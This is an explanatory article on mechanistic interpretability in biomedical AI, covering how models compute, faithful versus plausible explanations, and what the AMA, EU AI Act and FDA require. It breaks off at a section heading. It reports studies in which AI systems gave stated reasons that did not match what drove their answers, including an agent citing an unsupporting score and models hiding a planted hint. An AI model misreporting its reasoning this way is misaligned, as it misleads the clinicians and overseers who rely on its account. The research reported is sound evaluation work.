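# Mechanistic interpretability in biomedicine: why explanations of AI models are demanded and whether they can be trusted

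## What is inside a biomedical model and what it means to explain it

Many AI models used in biology and medicine are neural networks, which compute their outputs through long chains of arithmetic with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by correcting the network's errors on one example after another, so nobody writes down the rule that the finished network applies. Its developers can list every weight and still not know why it scored one patient's sample higher than another's. Mechanistic interpretability studies a network's internal computation to find which parts cause its outputs. Researchers in biomedicine hope to use it to check models before anyone relies on them and to learn biology from models that predict well.

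### From a blood sample to a probability

A biomedical model might take the DNA in a blood sample and return the probability that the patient has cancer. Dying cells shed fragments of DNA into the bloodstream, and this cell-free DNA carries traces of the cells it came from. *The effects of bioinformatics preprocessing on cell-free DNA fragment analysis* notes that fragments from tumours are generally shorter than those from blood cells. Berman, Erdman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-read sequencing identifies aberrant fragmentation patterns linked to elevated cell-free DNA levels*, put the characteristic fragment length at about 167 letters, which spans one nucleosome, the protein spool around which cells wind their DNA. Some letters also carry a methyl group, a chemical tag whose pattern differs between cell types.

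A sequencing machine turns each fragment into text, and software splits the text into tokens, the basic units of the network's input: here the four DNA letters and a mark for a methyl group. Each token becomes a list of numbers. A layer of the network multiplies those numbers by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the totals, such as replacing every negative total with zero. The resulting list is the layer's activation, and it is the input of the next layer. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write the whole chain in a line which, for n layers and an input x, comes to

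a₀ = x,  aₖ = fₖ(aₖ₋₁) for k = 1, …, n,  y = aₙ

where fₖ is the computation of layer k, aₖ its activation and y the output. There is nothing else inside. An explanation of a model's internals is an account of these activations and of the functions between them.

The blood model has to give one answer for a patient with millions of fragments, so it combines the fragments' embeddings (an embedding is an activation that represents an input) into one embedding per region of the genome, then combines the region embeddings into one for the patient. The real Alzheimer's detector in Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* does the same. The blood model's last layer turns the patient's embedding into a score s, and the formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score into a probability.

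Suppose the patient's embedding held only two numbers, the methylation level m and the share q of fragments with an unusual length, and the last layer computed s = 0·m + 3·q − 1. A patient with m = 0.7 and q = 0.6 would get s = 0.8 and a probability of about 0.69. Real embeddings usually contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, and one number may mix several properties (Cai, Kleist and colleagues, 2026, *AI for Biologists*), so nobody can read them directly.

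### The kinds of biomedical model

Most of the models that biologists and clinicians now want explained are foundation models, which developers train on unlabelled data and then adapt. Developers commonly train the network by hiding part of each example, having the network predict the hidden part, and adjusting its weights to reduce its errors. To adapt the trained network, they either train a small model on its embeddings or fine-tune the network, which means training it further on a labelled dataset.

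Protein models such as ESM2 take a sequence of amino acids, one token each, and their embeddings help predict a protein's structure or the damage a mutation does. DNA models such as Nucleotide Transformer and Evo 2 do the same for genomes; the blood model belongs to this family. Single-cell models such as Geneformer and scGPT, trained on measurements from tens of millions of cells, take a list of the genes active in one cell. Medical image models take scans or tissue slides and classify them, outline lesions or predict how a disease will progress. *Foundation Models Meet Medical Image Interpretation* (Jiao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cites one trained on more than 100,000 slides and used for gastric and colorectal cancer. Clinical language models answer medical questions in prose and, unlike the others, also write out reasons for their answers.

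The choice of token limits what any explanation can refer to. Geneformer receives genes ranked by activity, without the amounts, so an explanation of its internals can refer to how much of a gene's product a cell contained only through that ranking. Nucleotide Transformer reads DNA six letters at a time, which makes a change in a single letter harder to isolate.

Biological models are also harder to check than language models. Any fluent reader can check a language model's grammar, but the rules by which DNA letters or genes combine are largely unknown. When a biological model does well on a test, Cai and colleagues write, it can be hard to tell whether it has learned a general principle or a shortcut that happens to work on that test. For example, amino acids that touch in a folded protein tend to mutate together in evolution, so a model can predict which ones touch without representing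 the physical forces that fold the protein.

### Three kinds of explanation

Some models need no separate explanation because a person can read them. A statistician could replace the blood model with a decision tree, or with a formula that adds up a dozen measurements of fragment length, each weighted by a visible coefficient. The model is then its own explanation, so the explanation cannot misrepresent it. However, somebody must choose the measurements in advance, and the formula may predict less well.

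A post-hoc explanation keeps the complicated model and applies a separate method to it after training. For the blood model, this might be an attribution, a score for how much each fragment or region contributed to this patient's 0.69. Such a score can point to a region of the genome without showing whether its methylation, the lengths of its fragments, or the number of fragments mattered.

A mechanistic account describes the causes of a model's output inside the network. For example, early layers might count the letters in each fragment, later layers might average the counts over a region, and the last layer might turn an unusual average into a higher score. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. The paper also classes this work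 as post-hoc because it starts after training. That is accurate about timing, but a mechanistic account requires examining the network's internals, whereas an attribution method may need only its inputs and outputs.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw the boundary more tightly. For them an explanation counts as mechanistic only if it meets four conditions:

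- It is model-level: it concerns the network itself and leaves out the software around it. A hospital's rule that every score above 0.5 leads to a scan falls outside.
- It is ontic: the things it names really exist in the network and are not just convenient fictions.
- It is causal-mechanistic: it follows the steps from input to output without a gap. A correlation between methylation and the score does not qualify, and neither does the remark that the model is there to find tumours, which explains by purpose.
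- It is falsifiable: some test could show it to be wrong.

They also concede that mechanistic interpretability rests on explanatory optimism, their term for the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn, if those algorithms generalise to new data. The blood model's training does not guarantee this.

### Faithful and plausible

Suppose an oncologist is convinced by an attribution for the blood model because it shows high scores around a well-known cancer gene. The model may have responded only to the length of the fragments there. Jacovi and Goldberg lay out the relevant distinction in a 2020 paper, and *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) restates it. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation convinces a reader, and faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects the model's own reasoning. An expert's approval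 measures only plausibility. A doctor may also reject a faithful explanation, since an accurate account of a badly trained model will look absurd to her.

Cai and colleagues describe a case in which researchers asked an AI agent, a language model that calls other software, which gene explains a DNA variant's effect on cholesterol. The agent named SORT1, which experiments had already established as the right gene. It cited the score from AlphaGenome, a model that predicts gene activity from DNA, as its reason. But AlphaGenome had scored two other genes higher. Checking only the answer would not have revealed that the stated reason was false.

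In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) looked for the same fault in three commercial language models (ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5), using 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They blanked out the models' stated reasoning steps one at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. In another test, they added a hint that pointed to a wrong option. The models followed the hint in 74% to 85% of cases, but ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned it in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. The hint test seems to provide better evidence. A model that loses one step may recover the point from the rest of the question, but in the hint test the experimenters know what changed the answer and can see when the explanation leaves it out.

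Accuracy does not remove the need for such tests. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that, across 150 exam questions, correct answers often had lower causal faithfulness than incorrect ones. It compares the models to a student who has memorised that confused elderly patients usually have delirium. Researchers have not settled on how to measure faithfulness, and the proxies they use rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that conclusions drawn from these proxies can vary across tasks and models.

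"Faithful" has a weak and a strong sense. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer. A simple formula that reproduced the blood model's probability for every patient would be behaviourally faithful. But it could compute those probabilities differently from the model, so the two might give different results on samples from another hospital.

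### Four claims about one finding

The sentence "the model detects cancer from unusual fragment lengths" can make four separate claims:

1. The model represents fragment length: its activations carry the information.
2. The model uses that information to produce its output.
3. The finding is true of the biology: cancer really does change fragment length.
4. Knowing it improves a decision about a patient or an experiment.

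In the small example, the model represents methylation without using it. A researcher could recover m exactly from the patient's embedding, but the last layer multiplies m by zero. Setting m to 0 therefore leaves the probability at 0.69, while setting q to 0 lowers the score to −1 and the probability to about 0.27. Joshi and colleagues use causal inference to state the general rule that an observed association does not establish what an intervention would do, because some other property in an earlier layer may drive both the activation and the output.

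In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) examined the attention heads of scGPT and Geneformer, the components that set how strongly each gene's activation draws on the others. Early layers contained patterns that matched interactions between proteins, and late layers contained patterns that matched gene regulation. But switching off the heads associated with regulation did not measurably worsen the predictions he tested.

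A model can also rely on a signal that does not come from the disease. Berman and colleagues found that blood samples left standing before processing accumulate DNA fragments of roughly 1,000 to 4,000 letters, because blood cells keep releasing DNA. Suppose the cancer patients' blood reached the laboratory by courier, while healthy volunteers gave theirs next door. Unusual fragment lengths would then mark the patients, q would drive the output, and setting q to 0 would lower the score exactly as before. No experiment on the network can show whether the tumour or the courier delay caused those lengths; that takes new samples from both groups, handled the same way. So far, the evidence is mixed on whether a good predictor's internals mirror real mechanisms. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) finds promising work on protein models and a "more cautionary tale" in single-cell models.

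A finding can also be true without being useful. Berman and colleagues conclude that the very short DNA fragments in some cancer samples, below 145 letters, are not artefacts of handling. But these samples contained raised levels of DNA from blood cells as well as from the cancer, so they suspect an inflammatory or other general response of the body. That may be of little help to a doctor who has to tell cancer from infection. The samples came from patients with stage III or IV cancer, most of them chosen for high levels of DNA in the blood, so the result does not bear directly on early detection.

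The claims do not quite form a hierarchy, though. If an investigator shows that the blood model relies on courier delays, the finding does not describe the biology, but it is very useful to the hospital that was about to buy the model.

### Comparison with other schemes

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the word "represent" more strictly. Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, they require that an activation carry the information, that the model use it, and that the activation be able to misrepresent. Copying it from one patient's run into another's should predictably make the model mistake the second patient for the first. By this definition, the unused m is not a representation. Papers use the word in different senses, so a claim to have found "a representation of methylation" may rest on a decoding test alone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of mechanistic interpretability covers only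 what the model represents and uses, so a complete and faithful account of a model that tracks courier delays would satisfy all four of their conditions. They say that the field of application, such as medical diagnosis, is of secondary interest to them.

In August 2026, Kendiukhov, who leads a research programme on biological models, proposed a finer scale that ranks the possible results of such research on six levels.

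| Level | Result | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers can decode a biological property from the model | Represented |
| 2 | An internal feature has a coherent biological meaning | Represented |
| 3 | The feature adds information beyond simple baselines and known confounders | Represented, with rival accounts excluded |
| 4 | Intervening on the feature changes the model's computation | Used |
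| 5 | The result carries over to other data, models or species, or becomes a tool in its own right | Partial evidence of truth |
| 6 | The feature predicts an unknown biological fact, and a later experiment confirms it | True of the biology |

He thinks most of the hard work begins between levels 3 and 5. The scale is better than the four claims at separating weak from strong evidence that a model represents something, and level 3 in particular catches findings that a much simpler analysis would have produced. Level 5 calls for some caution, because a shortcut also carries over between hospitals if they all handle patients' blood in the same way. The levels are ordered more by ambition than by logic, since a feature the model never uses could still lead a biologist to a real discovery. The scale has no level for whether a finding improves a decision, which a clinician would most want to know.

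## Who asks for explanations and what they require

Physicians, regulators and scientists all ask for explanations of AI models, but they have different decisions to make. A doctor must decide whether to act on a model's score, a regulator whether a company may sell the software, and a drug researcher whether a highly ranked protein is worth a year of laboratory work. The demand to look inside models comes mainly from scientists. The American Medical Association's policies and the main European and American rules require documentation and reasons that people can use, but not a mechanistic account of the model, though one European provision gives inspectors access to the trained model as a last resort.

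### Physicians

The American Medical Association (AMA), the main professional body of US doctors, adopted a policy on explainable AI in June 2025. The policy has no legal force, but it guides what the AMA asks of lawmakers and developers. Robeznieks (2025), in *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians*, lists its main points:

- Explainable AI with data on safety and efficacy should be the expected form of clinical AI tools. Exceptions should be rare and justified, and even they need safety and efficacy data before anyone adopts or approves them.
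- A tool counts as explainable only if a qualified human can interpret its explanation of how it arrived at its output, and can act on that explanation.
- Only independent third parties, such as regulators or medical specialty societies, should judge whether a tool is explainable. A developer's own declaration does not count.
- Explainability is no substitute for other ways of establishing safety and efficacy, such as randomised trials.
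- A developer's worries about intellectual property should not outweigh the need for an explanation.

The AMA council that wrote the underlying report admitted that "the concept of explainability is hard to explain", and the delegates asked for a list of agreed definitions. The council's main argument, according to the AMA, was that an unexplained tool takes the clinician's training and expertise out of the decision. Clinicians may feel compelled to act on a conclusion without knowing where it came from or being able to assess its accuracy.

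Suppose the blood model from the previous section gives a patient a 0.69 probability of cancer, with the explanation that unusual fragment lengths raised the score. An oncologist can interpret this explanation and act on it, because she can find out how long the sample stood before processing and, if necessary, draw another. She probably couldn't act on a list of the fifty genome regions with the highest attribution scores.

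Both explanations could still be unfaithful. The AMA asks for an account of how the device arrived at its output, which rules out an explanation that is merely plausible, but its policy includes no test to distinguish them. An experienced doctor can judge whether an explanation is usable, but judging whether it is faithful requires experimenting on the model, at least by changing its inputs and running it again. The specialty societies that the AMA proposes as judges would therefore need access to the software and people who know how to test it, and the policy does not specify how they would get either.

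Under the AMA's rule, developers must always show that a tool is safe and effective, however well they can explain it. They must also explain the tool in all but rare cases, even if its safety and efficacy data are good. This second requirement is the controversial one, because doctors already prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands.

In June 2026 the delegates turned to the evidence behind a recommendation. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) reports that the AMA now wants physicians who use decision-support software to have enough information for a sound clinical decision. Depending on the tool, this may include the data sources and a grade for the quality of the medical evidence. A doctor could then see, for instance, whether a suggested treatment rests on several large trials or a handful of case reports. The AMA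 also plans to work with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards for attributing and checking that evidence.

Developers can meet this demand without explaining the model's computation, by having the software display its sources. However, displaying the sources does not show that they produced the recommendation. In the SORT1 case, the AI agent cited a score that did not support its answer. A doctor who opened the source would have caught the error, so graded and checkable evidence protects her if she has time to read it.

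The 2026 policies also cover insurers, which increasingly use algorithms to refuse, reduce or end payment for care. The AMA will press for laws that make an insurer give the physician and the patient the "specific clinical logic", the evidence and the version history of any tool behind such a refusal. It also wants audits at least once a year, and again whenever the model, its training data or the relevant clinical guidelines change materially. An insurer whose software applies written rules could comply by disclosing the rule. If the software is a neural network, the insurer might state a medical criterion that the network never applied, and the patient would then appeal against the wrong reason. Faithfulness therefore matters more here than it does for a doctor who can check the evidence herself.

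The delegates asked for legislation requiring transparent, auditable safety and efficacy data for tools that act with some autonomy, such as software that renews prescriptions. They also want these tools to work at the direction of the treating physician and comply with the AMA's existing AI policy.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and many of its duties apply only to systems classed as high-risk. An AI medical device generally falls in this class if device law requires an independent body to assess it before sale. Under the Act, the company that develops a system is its provider, and an organisation that uses it, such as a hospital, is its deployer.

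Under the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, providers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". For example, suppose the makers of the blood model told a hospital that about 69 in 100 validation patients with similar scores had cancer, that accuracy fell in patients with infections, and that staff must process samples within a few hours. The hospital could then interpret a score of 0.69 quite well without learning anything about the network's layers.

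Article 13 also requires the instructions for use to state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and robustness, the foreseeable circumstances that could change these, and any known risks to health or fundamental rights. Providers must describe the system's performance for particular groups of people "when appropriate", and its ability to supply information that explains its output "where applicable". A provider whose software highlights suspicious regions on a scan has to describe that feature, but the item does not clearly oblige other providers to build one. Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, read the Act as technology-neutral. They say explanation methods can help a provider comply, but the Act does not mandate any particular one.

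The European Commission's *Article 14* deals with the people who oversee a system while it is in use. Providers must enable them, as appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available;
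- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case;
- interrupt the system or stop it safely.

A faithful explanation would help with the first and third of these. Its effect on the second is harder to predict, because a convincing explanation may encourage people to rely on the machine.

The right to an explanation is in the European Commission's *Article 86*; neither of the other two articles gives patients anything directly. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A person who considers those effects harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. A hospital might answer that its triage software gave her a low priority because of her recorded pulse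 and age, and that a nurse reviewed the ranking and left it unchanged. This answer describes a procedure that included the model. It would have to be accurate about what drove the ranking, but it need not describe the model's activations.

However, the right covers only the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency triage and the pricing of health insurance. If software is high-risk only because it is a medical device, a patient whose scan it processes has no right to an explanation under Article 86. She may have a claim under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which gives people rights over decisions made solely by automated means, but this may not apply if a radiologist makes the final decision. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc argues that the GDPR right takes precedence where both rights could apply.

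### When the European duties begin

Hospitals cannot rely on most of these provisions yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 13 and 14 will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to medical devices from 2 August 2028. Even then, if a type and model of device was lawfully on the market before the deadline, companies may keep selling it without meeting the new duties as long as they do not significantly change its design. A hospital could therefore buy a new unit of an old model in 2029 and receive none of the information that Article 13 requires.

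The timing of Article 86 is less clear. The online copy of the Act at artificialintelligenceact.eu (*Article 86*) gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. The Omnibus recital explaining the delay mentions only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in the delayed sections, so it seems doubtful that a patient could enforce the right before December 2027.

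The content of the duties may also change. The Omnibus allows the Commission to limit several requirements, including those of Articles 13 and 14, for products already covered by legislation that gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), a Commission proposal of December 2025 would make device law the primary framework for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer designing a device today therefore cannot be sure which explanation duties it will face in 2028.

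### Access to the trained model

The Act comes closest to requiring access to a model's internals in its rules on inspection before sale. A notified body, an organisation that a government designates to certify products, examines the provider's technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Annex 7*, it can ask for more evidence or further tests, and it must run adequate tests of its own if the provider's do not satisfy it. If it has tried all other reasonable means and they have proved insufficient, it can make a reasoned request for access to the trained model, including the relevant parameters. The Omnibus confirms that this power extends to medical devices.

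This provision gives an inspector a right of access but does not require the provider to explain how the model works. The inspector would learn little from the weights alone, but could run the trained model and switch off internal parts or copy activations from one patient's case into another's. Those tests could check a provider's claim that the model relies on fragment length and ignores the time a sample spent in transit. The provision does not require the inspector to run them, and doctors, hospitals and patients get no comparable access.

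### The US Food and Drug Administration

In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether clinicians can review the reasons for its recommendations. Congress exempted some decision-support software from device regulation in 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued as final guidance in January 2026, explains how the agency applies the exemption. Software must meet four criteria. The fourth, in the copy of the guidance published as Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), requires that the software be intended to enable a health professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when diagnosing or treating an individual patient.

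Decision-support software that fails the exemption test can still be sold, but the FDA regulates it as a device, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). Developers can therefore often choose between making the basis of a recommendation reviewable and going through device regulation.

The law firm Frier Levitt summarises the FDA's recommendations for meeting the fourth criterion. The software or its labelling should identify the intended use, patient population and required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. An article in the National Law Review adds that the software should show the clinician relevant information about the particular patient, along with other knowns and unknowns. Only the patient-specific information bears on why this patient received this recommendation, while the items Frier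 Levitt lists describe the algorithm in general. All of this is documentation or display that requires no access to activations or weights.

This works better when the clinician could have reached the conclusion herself. Suppose a program recommends a lower dose of a drug because the patient's kidney function is poor, and shows the laboratory result and the dosing guideline. A doctor can check both and decide for herself. It matters little to her whether the program reached its recommendation in some other way, as long as it did not leave out a fact against lowering the dose. She cannot check the blood model's output like this, because nobody can look at millions of DNA fragments and form an opinion. The exemption also does not cover software that analyses medical images or signals from diagnostic laboratory instruments, however good its explanations are. Many of the models that researchers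 most want to understand are therefore regulated devices in the United States, and the fourth criterion does not apply to them.

Another article in the National Law Review reports that the FDA will also consider how urgent the clinician's decision is and how far the software automates it. When a patient needs treatment within minutes of an alarm, a nurse may have no time to review even an excellent explanation. An explanation that passes the test in an outpatient clinic could therefore fail it in an emergency department.

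The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI in drug development focuses on whether a model is credible enough for a particular job. It applies to companies that use a model's results to support a regulatory decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. These companies should define the question, the model's role in answering it, and the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model's result and how serious a wrong decision would be. They should then gather evidence in proportion to that risk and document the model, its data and its performance. They can do all this without a mechanistic explanation of the model. The draft also excludes the use of AI to discover drugs, so it does not require a company to explain a model's ranking of proteins when it uses that ranking to choose a drug target.

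### Scientists

Drug researchers have their own reasons for wanting an explanation at that early stage. Onkar Singh Gujral, a doctoral student at MIT, is the lead author of a paper that examined the protein model ESM with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned features. He told IBM in an interview that explaining such models would first of all build trust, especially in the choice of drug targets. He also thought it might help people discard unpromising candidates, and that a team could more easily justify spending money on a candidate if it could explain why the model identified it as promising.

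These uses need different evidence. Suppose a model ranks 200 proteins, and one scores highly because of a feature that responds to a known binding site. The researcher now has a hypothesis to test at the bench. If another protein scores highly only because its sequence is unusually long, she can drop it without an experiment. In both cases she has to know that the feature influenced the score. Before she commits a large budget to the first protein, she also needs evidence that the binding site matters in a living cell, which the model cannot supply.

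The MIT results that IBM describes support only part of this. Bonnie Berger, the paper's senior author, said that her team compared the learned features with the model's original neurons, using protein families, protein names and a standard vocabulary of protein functions. The learned features were easier to interpret in every layer the team tested. This is evidence about what the model represents, but it does not establish that a given feature raised a given drug target's score, which a researcher would need to know before discarding a candidate because of that feature.

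Michal Rosen-Zvi, who directs healthcare and life sciences at IBM Research, put more weight on finding faults. Flawed data or quirks of the model can distort a prediction, she told IBM, and transparency makes such problems easier to detect and correct. She also expects interpretability to speed up the validation of hypotheses and to help scientists present a model's results to colleagues, regulators and funders. She acknowledged that models designed to be interpretable are often less powerful than opaque ones. IBM publishes biomedical models and expects transparency to bring wider adoption, so its staff have an interest in the argument. The interviews offer no figures for time or money saved.

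Researchers in medical imaging make a more technical demand. MICCAI, a conference on medical image computing, accepted a workshop on the subject for its October 2026 meeting in Abu Dhabi. The organisers, most of them from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, argue in MI4MedFM's *Mechanistic Interpretability for Medical Foundation Models* (2026) that high-stakes clinical use needs "more than saliency maps or attention plots". A saliency map colours the parts of an image that received high attribution scores, and an attention plot shows which parts of the input a model's attention heads weighted most. If a map highlights a shadow on a lung, a radiologist knows where to look but not whether the model responded to the shadow's shape, its brightness, or a marker that one hospital's scanner prints beside it.

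The organisers invited papers on methods that examine a network's internals, including sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and activation patching, which copies an activation from the model's run on one input into its run on another. They also want tests of whether the mechanisms found this way agree with established medical concepts and with the model's behaviour. Much of the programme concerns failures such as shortcuts, biases and hallucinations, which the organisers hope to trace to their source in the network and correct by editing or steering the model. Another goal is to monitor deployed models for unsafe internal states. Monitoring and correction would be directly useful to hospitals, and Article 14 gives developers a reason to want them because it requires that overseers be able to notice malfunctions. However, the call for papers only describes what researchers hope to achieve,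 and experiments are needed to show whether the methods work.

Other scientists hope to discover new biology. Goodfire examined its Alzheimer's detector to look for a new class of biomarker, and Kendiukhov puts a confirmed prediction of a previously unknown biological fact at the top of his scale. Scientists with this aim use the model as a source of hypotheses, so it does not need to be good enough to use on patients.

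### The claims behind each demand

None of these groups uses the four claims from the previous section, so the last column of the table is an inference from what each group has to decide.

| Who asks | For what decision | Which claims must hold |
|---|---|---|
| A physician, under the AMA's 2025 policy | Whether to act on a model's output for one patient | The model uses what the explanation names; knowing it improves the decision |
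| A physician reviewing a recommendation, under the AMA's 2026 policy or the FDA's fourth criterion | Whether the evidence supports the recommendation | The stated basis is true; knowing it improves the decision |
| A physician or patient facing an insurer's refusal | Whether and how to appeal | The tool used the stated logic; the logic is medically true |
| A hospital, under Article 13 and Article 14 | When to rely on a system, override it or stop it | The information improves the decision; if the system explains its outputs, the model uses what it names |
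| A person affected by a decision, under Article 86 | Whether to contest the decision | The stated elements really determined it, including anything attributed to the model |
| The FDA, under its draft guidance on drug development | Whether to accept a model's result as evidence about a drug | None about internals; the model must perform well enough for the stated job |
| A drug researcher choosing a target | Which candidates to test and which to drop | The model uses the feature; to justify a large investment, the finding must also be true of the biology |
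| A researcher or developer looking for faults | Whether to correct the data or the model | The model uses the suspect signal; knowing it improves the decision |
| A biologist looking for new knowledge | Which experiment to run next | The model represents the property; the experiment then tests whether it is true of the biology |

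## Whether tested accuracy can take the place of an explanation

Some philosophers and physicians think the AMA is wrong to demand explanations as well as trials. They argue that if careful tests show a model is accurate, a doctor has as much reason to use it as to prescribe a well-tested drug, and that waiting for an explanation may lead to avoidable deaths. Their opponents reply that a model can pass its tests for bad reasons, and that even an accurate model does not help patients if doctors ignore or misread its output.

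Much of the dispute is about how much validation can show. Validation means running a finished model on cases whose answers the testers already know. Internal validation uses cases the developers held back from the training data, and external validation uses patients from other places or later years. A clinical trial goes further and compares how patients fare with and without the model.

### The comparison with drugs

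The philosopher Alex John London made the case for accuracy in a 2019 essay. As Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard recount in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2023), he pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works, and have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century though its mechanism is still uncertain. Medical theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would keep the cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. London argued that where doctors know so little about causes, the results of a good trial are better evidence than a plausible explanation. He called a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is evidence that patients gain something in return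 for the lost accuracy.

London wanted more than a developer's accuracy figure. He wanted hospitals to use each system only for tasks on which testers had validated it, and he wanted trials that measure outcomes that matter to patients. Regulators have often required less. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) reported that the FDA had cleared most AI devices by a route that requires a device to be equivalent to one already on the market and usually doesn't require a clinical trial.

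The comparison with drugs is also imperfect because a model's inputs change with the scanner, the laboratory and the way staff keep records, whereas an aspirin tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital. A successful trial of the blood model at a hospital that processes blood within two hours is therefore weak evidence that the model will work at one that receives its samples by courier. Hatherley and colleagues accept that London's examples show opaque systems should not be banned, but deny that the examples show opaque and readable systems to be equally good.

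### Reliability without transparency

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, supply a theory of knowledge to go with this position. They call it computational reliabilism. A doctor has good reason to believe a result if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can follow the process. Their example is a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. The evidence for its reliability would come from four sources:

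- verification and validation, which compare its outputs with known solutions and with experimental data;
- robustness analysis, which asks whether a result is merely an artefact of how the developers built the model;
- the record of successful and failed uses of such systems;
- the judgement of experts.

Their formal claim is a comparison. Let T mean that the next result is trustworthy, R that a reliable process produces it, and L that the earlier results came from an unreliable process that got lucky. Then

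P(T | R) > P(T | L)

This is hard to deny, but it doesn't show how large P(T | R) is or whether the next patient resembles those in the tests. A hospital needs to know both before buying the program.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation methods only move the problem of opacity from the model to the method. If a method indicates that a skin-cancer classifier relied on a mole's size, shape and colour, the doctor has only an appealing picture and a belief that it matches what the classifier did. To justify that belief, she would have to understand the method, which is itself an algorithm and may be just as opaque.

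This is a good argument against accepting a picture because it looks sensible. But under computational reliabilism, an opaque explanation method could earn trust as an opaque classifier does, by passing tests. For example, an investigator can change the mole's colour in the image and check whether the classifier's output changes as the explanation predicts. Durán and Jongsma also propose transparency as a further indicator of reliability. At one point they call it necessary, though not sufficient, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that reliability does not require it.

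Durán and Jongsma do not think that a justified belief is enough to justify treatment. Suppose a reliable model finds that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One doctor starts antibiotics at once, and another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both accept the prediction and put safety first, but they disagree about which risk is worse, so explaining the model would not entirely settle whether to treat. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) took up this gap between belief and action in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. They found some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still saw reasons for fear.

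### Explanations that mislead

Babic and colleagues criticize post-hoc explanations. Typically, a second, simpler algorithm learns to imitate the black box's outputs, and the developer presents the simpler one as the explanation. The imitation cannot be perfect, or the black box would be unnecessary. The reasons drawn from it may therefore have no causal connection with the prediction, and a doctor who reads them gets what Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding". They add that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, and that someone who uses such explanations to investigate a mistake may look for the cause in the wrong place.

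They warn regulators that if the law allowed only models that a simple algorithm can imitate well, developers would have to give up some of the most accurate models for images and genetic sequences. They would prefer clinical trials, at least for some higher-risk devices, and software that lets users change the inputs and see how the output changes.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, replies that even an approximate explanation can improve users' working knowledge of a system and the accuracy of clinicians who use it. Whether it does has to be tested in experiments with clinicians. The objection that an explanation only imitates the black box does not directly apply to mechanistic interpretability, which studies the black box itself.

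In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explainability methods are unlikely to bring trust, transparency or less bias to decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation as a more direct way to achieve these goals, and they warn against making explainability a condition of clinical use.

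Validation also has limits, because it measures accuracy across many patients and a doctor has to judge one. *Stop comparing spells* (Mangalam and Kiyono, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that flags 80% of patients who have sepsis (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 85% of the others unflagged (its specificity). If 50 of 1,000 patients on a ward develop sepsis, the model flags 40 of them and about 143 of the other 950, so a flagged patient has a 22% chance of sepsis. Suppose it flags a woman whose vital signs are normal. Her doctor would like to know whether the model picked up a subtle trend or merely a medication list like those of septic patients, but the 22% is an average over both possibilities. An unfaithful explanation would not help either, and could make the doctor more confident in the wrong answer.

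### Readable models and the people who use them

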